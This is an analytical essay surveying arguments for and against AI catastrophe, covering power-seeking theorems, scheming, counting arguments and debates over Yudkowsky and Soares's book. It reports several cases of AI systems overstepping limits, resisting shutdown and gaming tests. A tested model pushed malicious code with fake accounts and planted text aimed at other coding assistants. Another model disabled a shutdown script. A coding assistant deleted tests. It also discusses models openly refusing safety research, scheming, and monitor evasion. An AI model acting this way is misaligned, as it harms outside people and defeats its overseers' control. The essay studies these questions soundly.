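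Turner and colleagues' result remains true in every row of the table. If one of four outcomes gets a bonus, in three of the four possible cases the bonus goes to a continuing outcome. But the developers chose which outcome got the bonus. Thorstad makes this objection using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, the vast majority of ways to shuffle the values favour a crime, but neither fact makes him any more likely to commit one.

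Defenders can answer that the real world offers far more than three ways to continue. With a thousand continuing outcomes, the probability that continuing is best rises from 75% to 99.9% without a shutdown bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, it rises from 27% to only about 50%, because no continuing outcome can be worth more than 1, and shutdown exceeds that half the time. If some outcomes could be worth vastly more than others, extra options would eventually outweigh any fixed bonus. The dispute is therefore partly about whether there is a limit to how much an AI would value any outcome, which the theorems don't settle.

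A better reply, made by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023, is that training fixes an agent's goals only for the situations it covers, so the counting argument still applies to new ones. Suppose training has set the reward for shutdown as high as 0.8, but the agent then meets ten outcomes that were not in training and whose rewards are still random. The probability that at least one of them beats shutdown is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

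This reply depends on a new bridge premise, that what a system learned in training says little about how it will value unfamiliar outcomes. Thorstad thinks this is plausible for small agents in simple games but not for a language model, whose training text covers nearly all areas of human knowledge. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is evidence about what a model says when asked, but the premise about pursuit concerns what a model does.

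### Other gaps between the theorems and disempowerment

An agent that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily seeking control over people. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the move from one to the other premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe uses shutdown avoidance to answer the objection that people could simply switch off a system that was seeking control. Shutdown avoidance doesn't show that the system would seek control. The meaning of "power" also changes, because in the theorems it is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. A defender can fairly say that a machine that resists its off switch has already taken something important from its operators, but the step from there to control over humanity still needs an argument.

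The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If shutdown in the small example becomes four harmless outcomes, the shutdown side has four of the seven and most shuffles favour it. This result would imply that adding harmless states is an easy way to make AI safe. A sensible agent probably wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, but rejecting the result for that reason requires knowing what agents care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such knowledge.

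An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), is directly about resources. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent separate preferences for each. The agent strips resources from any region it is indifferent to if it can use them elsewhere. It does the same to a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region. Thorstad replies that in the model's main example, designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had considered a similar case, in which an agent that gives the human region a large weight still rearranges it to suit its own preferences and burns what is left over. Designers would therefore have to get right both what the agent wants for people and how much it cares about them, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that would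 be.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that such agents tend to do only three things: preserve their options, keep their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow does not find that they tend to acquire power over others, and adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

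Two of these tendencies are less reassuring than they sound. An agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to resist retraining, and one that wants to leave less to chance may see people's freedom to act as a source of chance. But either tendency could be slight, and Gallow's result gives no reason to think an agent would accept a catastrophe to act on it.

The best reply to Gallow is probably to stop assuming that an AI's desires are random. Companies train AI to carry out long practical projects, and money, computers and access help with nearly all of those. An argument that starts from these projects supports a stronger conclusion than one that starts from ignorance of the AI's goals, and critics can test it against what trained systems do. But the argument gives up some generality, since the thesis was attractive because it seemed to hold for almost any agent.

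### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Thorstad also complains that many arguments treat AI as a wise fool, clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand the reasons against doing so. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had made a more precise version of this charge in 2021. They criticized combining the intelligence explosion with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

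Müller and Cannon argue that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. The explosion is supposed to produce general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their goals. The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A generally intelligent machine might think about its goal and reject it, whereas a machine with only instrumental intelligence might never reach the kind of superintelligence that the explosion is supposed to produce. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* therefore maps this as an attack on the inference. Someone could accept each premise in its own sense and still deny the conclusion, and the same is true of the gorilla argument.

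One answer is that the intelligence explosion needs only instrumental intelligence. The growth model for automated research includes how much research a system produces, but not whether it reflects on its final goals. The danger doesn't seem to require such reflection either, since a system could defeat people by being better at planning, persuasion and engineering. This answer repairs the argument unless research at the highest level turns out to require the ability to question one's own aims.

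Another answer, which *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* mentions, is that orthogonality holds for both kinds of intelligence. A confidence trickster may understand why his victims object and still not care. On this view, a superintelligence could understand ethics better than any philosopher and have no motive to act on it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motive to avoid it, so a defender who gives this answer takes a side in that debate. Gallow's result helps the defender a little, because if agents tend to preserve their current goals, a machine that could revise its goals would often have a reason not to.

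So Müller and Cannon's charge succeeds against the short version of the argument, and the repaired version needs the premise that greater understanding won't reliably bring better goals. They leave open the possibility that a sound version exists. Even with the repair, the orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it gives no evidence that training will produce a dangerous one.

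### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

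In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code and planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm but treats it as serious.

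Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model carry on in a simulation without internet access and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

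After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it still went on attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in three of them.

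These results bear on the premise about pursuit, and they weaken Thorstad's use of GPT-4o's answer, because a model can give the right moral judgment when asked and still act against it during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. All of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue, which the researchers call a form of "motivated reasoning". If they are right, an AI's other values may fail to restrain it because it convinces itself that they don't apply.

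Other models behaved better, so restraint is at least possible. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also made no attempt, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so a more capable model with the same values might have gone ahead.

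The improvement in Anthropic's newer models may come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. They suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, and a model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. This matters for the premise about typical goals, because only better training would show that developers can move a model's goals away from the dangerous ones.

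### Evidence about long-run goals

Mythos 5 acquired accounts and tried to gain unauthorised access because both were useful. This is the kind of instrumental behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, but it served a goal that AISI had set and that would end with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. The same explanation fits a well-known result from 2025, when Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems.

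Harmful conduct within a task is therefore not yet evidence of a long-run goal. Better evidence would be a model sacrificing its current task for a later advantage, or working towards the same unassigned end across many unrelated tasks. A defender of the argument can reply that the difference between pursuing a task and pursuing a long-run goal will shrink as tasks get longer. A system told to run a company for ten years has a long-run goal because its owners gave it one, and the methods that Mythos 5 used to capture a flag might then serve a much larger aim. This is a serious reply, and it means the argument needs people to hand over tasks that are long and open-ended enough, with little supervision, but doesn't need an AI with secret ambitions.

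Secret sabotage would be stronger evidence that a model has a goal of its own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, but they refused openly, which is very different from sabotaging it.

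*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but the search wouldn't reveal a goal that a model had never acted on.

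Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses hidden goals more directly, concluding that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, each rating such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the particular training process used, or Anthropic's alignment tests. Four weak reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they are at least partly independent. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the record of earlier models and the alignment test results could be misleading.

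## From wrong goals to human extinction

Much more would have to happen for an AI with a hidden long-run goal to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to argue for all the remaining steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known book about the danger. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

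*unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their premises cleanly. Reviewers have had to write their own lists, and the argument comes down to four claims:

1. Training does not give an AI the goals its developers intend.
2. Humanity gets only one real try at aligning a superintelligence.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would defeat everyone who resisted it.
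4. It would leave no humans alive.

The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training a system to succeed trains it to want things. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives their example of a chess program, which protects its queen because that helps it win.

Yudkowsky is nearly certain of the conclusion. According to Kraus, he once told a journalist that the man had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If each of the four claims had a probability of 90% given the ones before it, the argument would support a probability of only 66%. That would justify serious alarm, but not the certainty expressed in the book's title.

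### The analogy with evolution

The claim about goals relies on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that developers who train an AI to be helpful will likewise get one with strange aims of its own, and that these aims will show once the AI has more options.

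In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. A language model, by contrast, learns early on from human writing what "honest" and "harmless" mean, so later training can use those concepts. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith added that evolution never tested how humans would behave once they had condoms. Developers can test a model in new situations, and Kraus notes that they can also pause training and make changes.

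The analogy to evolution proves that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants that result. But it is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens, and developers have kinds of control that evolution lacked.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier doubts that the way developers make AI matters to the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that AIs are "grown, not crafted", but Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI writes that, as he remembers it, the older argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a procedure that would find them. Even if Harms is right, whether AIs are grown matters little to the argument of anyone who would have reached the same conclusion about a hand-written AI.

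### Counting goals

Another argument for the claim about goals is that most goals compatible with good behaviour in training are bad. Carlsmith gave a careful version in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

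This is the "strict" counting argument. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" one. Because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody, which wrongly concludes that training should produce networks that only memorise their examples. In the parody, there are more ways to memorise than to learn a real pattern, because a network that has learned the pattern must give specific answers on new data, while one that has memorised can give any answer. They apply this to a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to get every training example right, and nearly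 all of them fail on other pairs. Yet networks trained on this problem learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

Training succeeds even though bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks often lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

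The parody's target is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. The result depends on what counts as a possibility. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing its midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Similarly, counting an AI's possible goals, its possible behaviours or the possible settings of its network could give different answers.

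Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to count possible goals. The argument depends on the AI having a slot that training could fill with any goal, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They argue that training shapes behaviour, and that people then describe some of that behaviour as pursuing a goal.

One reader of *counting arguments in ai safety* replied that friendly goals would be rare on almost any way of counting, unless someone built friendliness into the method. The author answered that this merely counts the ways of counting, and drew a comparison with DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs because it selects for them. Other defenders of the counting argument point out that memorising was a problem until researchers found ways to avoid it, and that nobody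 has yet found a way to avoid scheming.

The parody defeats the strict argument by showing that a count alone doesn't predict what training will produce. The counting in the power-seeking theorems had the same weakness. The hazy argument survives as a request for an explanation. The two cases also differ in a way that helps Carlsmith. Researchers know that networks don't just memorise because they tested them on new data, but a schemer would pass most tests, since it behaves well until it has a real opportunity.

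### What training rewards

A comment on *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the arguments on both sides, gives a better reason to expect wrong goals. The commenter argues that training usually does favour one kind of system, but not the kind its engineers intended. Suppose an AI with a human-like concern for other people uses an extra 0.03% of its steps wondering what its overseers think of it while it solves mathematics problems. Training would then favour a less caring system that skipped those steps. The commenter's real example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter. The human ratings used in training rewarded agreeableness more than sincerity, so models learned to be agreeable.

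Even this explanation is uncertain. In the discussion under Harms's post, a MIRI researcher who had studied sycophancy revisited tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. Selecting answers that a model of human preferences rated highly increased only one of three kinds of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased two, but the model was already quite sycophantic before it began. The researcher concluded that nobody understands the causes well enough to draw confident lessons about superintelligence in either direction.

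A reader in the same discussion reports a plainer example from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reportedly kept trying to make a program pass its tests by deleting the tests, and often ignored clear instructions. Collier calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. She thinks companies could solve it if they made it a priority, but that it could be very bad in a much more intelligent AI that sought power.

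Reward hacking, such as a coding assistant deleting tests, supports the claim that AI systems can acquire goals their developers didn't intend, but it doesn't show that those systems would seek power. A model whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no reason to take over a country, but it might have a reason to control whoever grades it if its goal included all its future scores.

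Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of an AI growing into an alien shape. Sydney flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that by 2025 such open hostility had become "vanishingly rare". Harms doubts that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, and says that hostility is only one sign of things going wrong. Carlsmith thinks that people who count Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the rarity of later cases as evidence that it is easier. The episode shows that a large company released a model that behaved in ways the company can't have wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of its own, let alone one that required removing people.

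### How close is close enough

Suppose training does leave an AI with somewhat wrong goals. Behind the book's argument, Carlsmith finds an older and more general one, that an AI's motivations have to be "exactly right" or the result will be worthless to humans. Because "misaligned" again covers both "not exactly right" and "worthless," the step from one to the other is easy to miss.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks how large an error in an AI's values can be before it is fatal. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting in different circumstances, so human values occupy a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the outcome would be no worse on average than letting other people decide the future. Predicting doom requires knowing both how large an error is fatal and how large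 an error training leaves, and Grace thinks the first is unknown.

Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile". For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible. But image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and a programmer writing down human values from memory might similarly leave out a value.

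The kind of error can matter more than its size. Suppose, for example, that a share x of resources goes to pleasure, the remaining share y goes to novelty, and the future's true value is √(xy). The value is highest, at 0.5, when each gets half.

| What the AI maximises | Its choice of x and y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √(xy), the right formula | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| x^0.6 × y^0.4, slightly wrong weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.49 |
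| x alone, with novelty left out | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.51x + 0.49y, nearly equal weights but added | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The second row supports Grace and the third supports Yudkowsky. The last is the most worrying because the AI has all the right values and errs only in treating pleasure as a substitute for novelty. When resources are split 60 to 40, the right formula gives 0.49 and the additive one gives 0.50, so examples from ordinary life would hardly distinguish them. The formulas differ much only when something powerful maximizes one of them.

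Carlsmith accepts that an AI which pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would produce a nearly worthless world, but he denies that developers need to build such an AI. In Yudkowsky's terms, a "sovereign" AI has values so good that people could let it run everything with no power to correct it. A "corrigible" AI may have flawed values but accepts correction and doesn't try to take over. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as copying themselves to other computers or resisting shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better target for now but expect it to fail too.

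In his talk, Carlsmith said that nobody has produced an argument for the fragility of corrigibility to match the one for the fragility of value. An AI with alien motives will do strange things in some situations. Anyone who concludes that this leads to human extinction has to show that the AI will behave strangely in the situations that matter, and that it will do so by seeking power. Image classifiers, for instance, make mistakes that no human would make, yet they work well enough on most new pictures.

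An audience member objected that a powerful AI would search through a huge number of options, and that two similar sets of values disagree most about the extreme ones. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good reason for fear, but thought it applied less to a rule against certain actions. An honest person refuses to lie even when one lie would prevent five later ones, so she isn't trying to maximize honesty. He conceded that an AI with long-term aims might look for a harmful action that its rules didn't quite cover. So the book's argument is incomplete here, but nobody has shown that corrigibility will hold.

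Grace also doubts that useful AI would pursue its goals so relentlessly. A system could tidy a house or run a company's social media by following many learned responses, without looking for new ways to achieve its goals. Customers might prefer such a system, especially if relentless ones caused trouble. She adds that few people make plans a hundred years ahead, so there may be little money in building AIs that do. Companies have since put great effort into agents that plan and act by themselves, which weakens her point about learned responses more than her point about long-term plans.

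### One real try

The most detailed dispute about the book is over its claim that humanity gets only one real try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and securing a computer. A probe's faults may appear only after launch. A reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can respond, and a secure computer has to withstand an attacker searching for its weakest point. They argue that a superintelligence would combine these difficulties, and that a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

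Collier says that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid and sharp rise from AI below human level to AI above it on most or all mental tasks. She says the book barely argues for this premise, and she finds only two sentences about it, both in the introduction. If progress were continuous, she argues, developers could learn from a series of ever more capable systems and would have more than one chance. She therefore thinks Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for studying them to help.

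Harms takes her objection to be that the argument needs an intelligence explosion, and he replies that it doesn't. Another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, listed the book's main points, and Harms finds that the first four don't depend on how fast AI improves. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until people had lost control, to show that the explosion wasn't essential.

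Harms compares the single try to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have found too late for a second attempt. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would help, but a miss would still kill everyone. There is only one try because the problem is "global, lethal, and irreversible". As Harms reads him, Yudkowsky would call today's alignment research relevant but insufficient.

Collier replied in the comments under his post. She conceded that she had used the most extreme formulation but still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity". In the story, Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. By her account, it finishes with a new ability and desire to escape and to carry out a plan that gives it control of the world within months.

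Another reader said that Sable's behavior was new only in degree, because Sable still tries solutions to a problem until one works, as it always did. Earlier models had rewritten tests to pass them, and according to the book, models had considered ways to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Collier replied that the story needs the discontinuity if Sable's abilities are new in kind. If Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, then what developers learned from controlling those models should help them control Sable.

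The defender answered that the lessons do carry over and are discouraging. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. A monitor that watches for thoughts about gods throwing lightning may likewise miss thoughts about electricity and air pressure. Collier called the Sable story "a parable, not an argument". She said that supervision has also often worked, and that calling safeguards "shallow" and capabilities "deep" assumes the answer without arguing for it.

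Collier also got a detail wrong. She wrote that Sable develops its own non-human medium of thought, but in the story its engineers had already designed it to reason in numbers instead of words. A third reader pointed out that this hardly affects her objection. Sable later develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its monitors, so the story still depends partly on a sudden change.

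The two sides disagree about whether the argument needs this step partly because they mean different things by "one try". Harms means that the first misaligned AI able to take over will do so, leaving no second attempt. That could be true however slowly AI improves. Collier means that the attempt comes without useful practice, which depends on how much changes between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. The book's pessimistic conclusion depends on both claims, because engineers often succeed at the first real attempt after enough realistic practice.

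Harms and Collier also have different conclusions in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Harms puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if there is a discontinuity and 85% if there isn't. The step's weight is then only 0.10, and he can fairly say that it isn't load-bearing. If Collier's figures were 90% and 30%, the weight would be 0.60. But she is judging the book by the claim in its title, that everyone will die. If that means a probability of at least 95%, the conclusion fails without the discontinuity even on Harms's numbers.

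Collier and Harms moved closer to agreement once they had identified this difference. Collier wrote that the case might be plausible without a discontinuity but that she couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove its case with certainty, and said he hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. They still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe would be if progress were gradual. Fear of takeover doesn't require a belief in sudden jumps. Collier's review describes many AI safety researchers who doubt there will be an uncontrollable intelligence explosion but still think AI could take over the world.

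In a criticism close to Collier's, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use huge amounts of AI labour to align the next system, which could then help align its successor. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's case, similarly argued that superintelligence will arrive in a "crucially different" world if AIs as good as humans at most skilled work exist for several years first.

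Someone at MIRI replied to MacAskill with an analogy. A ruler says his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. But the army eventually grows large enough, and tests done while a coup would have failed may be poor evidence of how the general will act once it could succeed. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work done in the meantime, including work by AIs, would not be enough.

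The analogy shows that slow growth doesn't remove the first dangerous day, but only the general's opportunities have changed on that day. Carlsmith thinks the book treats two different situations as one. In the first, developers give more access and responsibility to an AI they have tested thoroughly. In the second, they train a more capable AI, whose motives may be new. He would try to make the first real chance of a takeover come from wider access, with the AI itself unchanged.

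That plan would narrow the gap between tests and reality, but it would work only if the AI wasn't hiding its intentions during the tests. Carlsmith says developers would first have to rule out scheming by some other method. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could kill everyone.

### Whether it would win

Harms says that the "It" in the book's title is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world", and that if anyone builds that, it will take over. Collier objects that this definition assumes the conclusion. She sees no reason why every misaligned superintelligence must be able to take over the world.

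"Superintelligence" has two meanings here. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as better than every human at almost every mental task. By that definition, their claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity needs evidence. If they instead mean a system that can defeat humanity, the claim is nearly true by definition, but nobody knows whether the systems companies are trying to build will qualify. Collier adds that no particular level of intelligence is enough by itself, because the ability to take over also depends on what everyone else does.

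The need for experiments is one likely obstacle. Takeover stories often involve new biological technology, and the biologists Collier has spoken to doubt that an AI could develop it without many slow trials in the real world. Kraus gives the book's answer, which is that a superintelligence would simulate what it could, learn more from existing data, design things with a wide margin for error and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories easy. AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 don't settle the matter, because mathematical proofs don't require laboratory experiments.

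Grace thinks people also confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from other continents. On this view, an AI somewhat more intelligent than any person would still be much weaker than the organisations it had to beat.

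A defender can reply that developers can run many copies of an AI, and enough copies would amount to an organisation. Grace herself expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. Her objection is therefore strongest against a scenario in which one system slightly above human level wins quickly, and much weaker against one in which millions of systems cooperate.

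It is unclear whether the AIs would cooperate. Kraus suggests that billions of capable AI agents might already exist when the first superintelligence appears, and that some of them could help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might work together and exclude humans. This answer assumes that aligning the weaker agents has also failed, and that AIs with different strange goals could trust one another enough to share the world after a takeover. Collier asks why even the copies of Sable should stay loyal to each other throughout a takeover.

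An AI would also have to want to try to take over. In his talk, Carlsmith said the book assumes an AI would have almost nothing to lose by trying, so even the slightest ambition would be enough. If an attempt might fail and lead to the AI's destruction, a weak desire for more resources may not outweigh the risk.

People would respond too, and Kraus finds the story weakest here. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. When Sable releases a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic even in 2025, and less plausible still for a world with AI as capable as Sable. He thinks job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism could alarm the public before then and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity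 isn't good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus says would need its own book. Testing and regulation would make it harder for Sable to succeed, but they wouldn't guarantee that people noticed a system trying to deceive them.

People might also lose control without a battle, even if no AI could ever have won one. One commenter on Harms's post expects AIs to take over jobs, wealth and positions of power gradually, with no single system that people must align on the first try. The commenter finds this reassuring because people could correct mistakes along the way. Another replied that the point of no return might pass unnoticed, long before anyone saw a takeover. But a gradual transfer of power gives less reason to predict that everyone will die.

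### Whether anyone would be left

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the last claim as almost obvious. They argue that there are many ways to fulfil a strange purpose, and that keeping people alive and flourishing is very unlikely to be the most efficient. They say an AI would no more do this by accident than people would happen to build every house with a prime number of stones. Collier notes that they answer objections, for example that humans might be useful to an AI as workers, trading partners or pets. She thinks some of the answers are good but points out that all of them date from 2008 or earlier.

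Transformer's *Book Review* objects that people haven't wiped out monkeys, although doing so might suit human aims better. But people have driven many other species to extinction without wanting to, usually because they wanted the land. Whether an AI would spare humans depends on how much it cared about them and how much it would gain by removing them. An AI that cared slightly might spare people if it gave up little by doing so, but without any concern for them it would have no reason to give up even that. The book's claim therefore requires that the AI not care about people at all, or care too little to forgo what it would gain by removing them. The argument that training produces imperfect goals doesn't establish either.

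Defenders have another reason to expect extinction. People could switch the AI off or build a rival to it, whereas monkeys pose no such threat to us. But this reason is in tension with the claim that the AI would win easily. A stronger AI would have less to fear from people, and it could prevent a rival by seizing the computer chips without killing their owners.

Carlsmith's version of the argument ends with a world that is "basically valueless according to humans", which leaves open whether any humans survive. Someone worried about existential catastrophe in general has little need for the claim that everyone would die, because a permanent loss of control over the future would already count as such a catastrophe.

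## Arguments that AI will bring abundance

Arguments for a very good future also depend on load-bearing steps. The two best-known arguments come from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into five to ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Both are describing the benefits of what they sell, and Amodei admits that doing so can make AI companies sound like propagandists.

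### Two statements of the case

Amodei starts from "powerful AI", a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His argument about medicine then has four premises:

1. Powerful AI arrives, and "everything goes right".
2. About one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
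3. Enough capable AI researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
4. The resulting treatments would reach patients within a few years.

Altman argues that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that AI will make both cheap because it speeds up AI research and because robots will eventually build more robots and data centres. With both of these "(and good governance)", he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". The argument therefore depends on good governance, and "theoretically" makes its conclusion a claim about what is possible. Elsewhere he drops both qualifications and says that the gains to quality of life "will be enormous".

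Getting from either statement to abundance for most people takes five steps.

| Step | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
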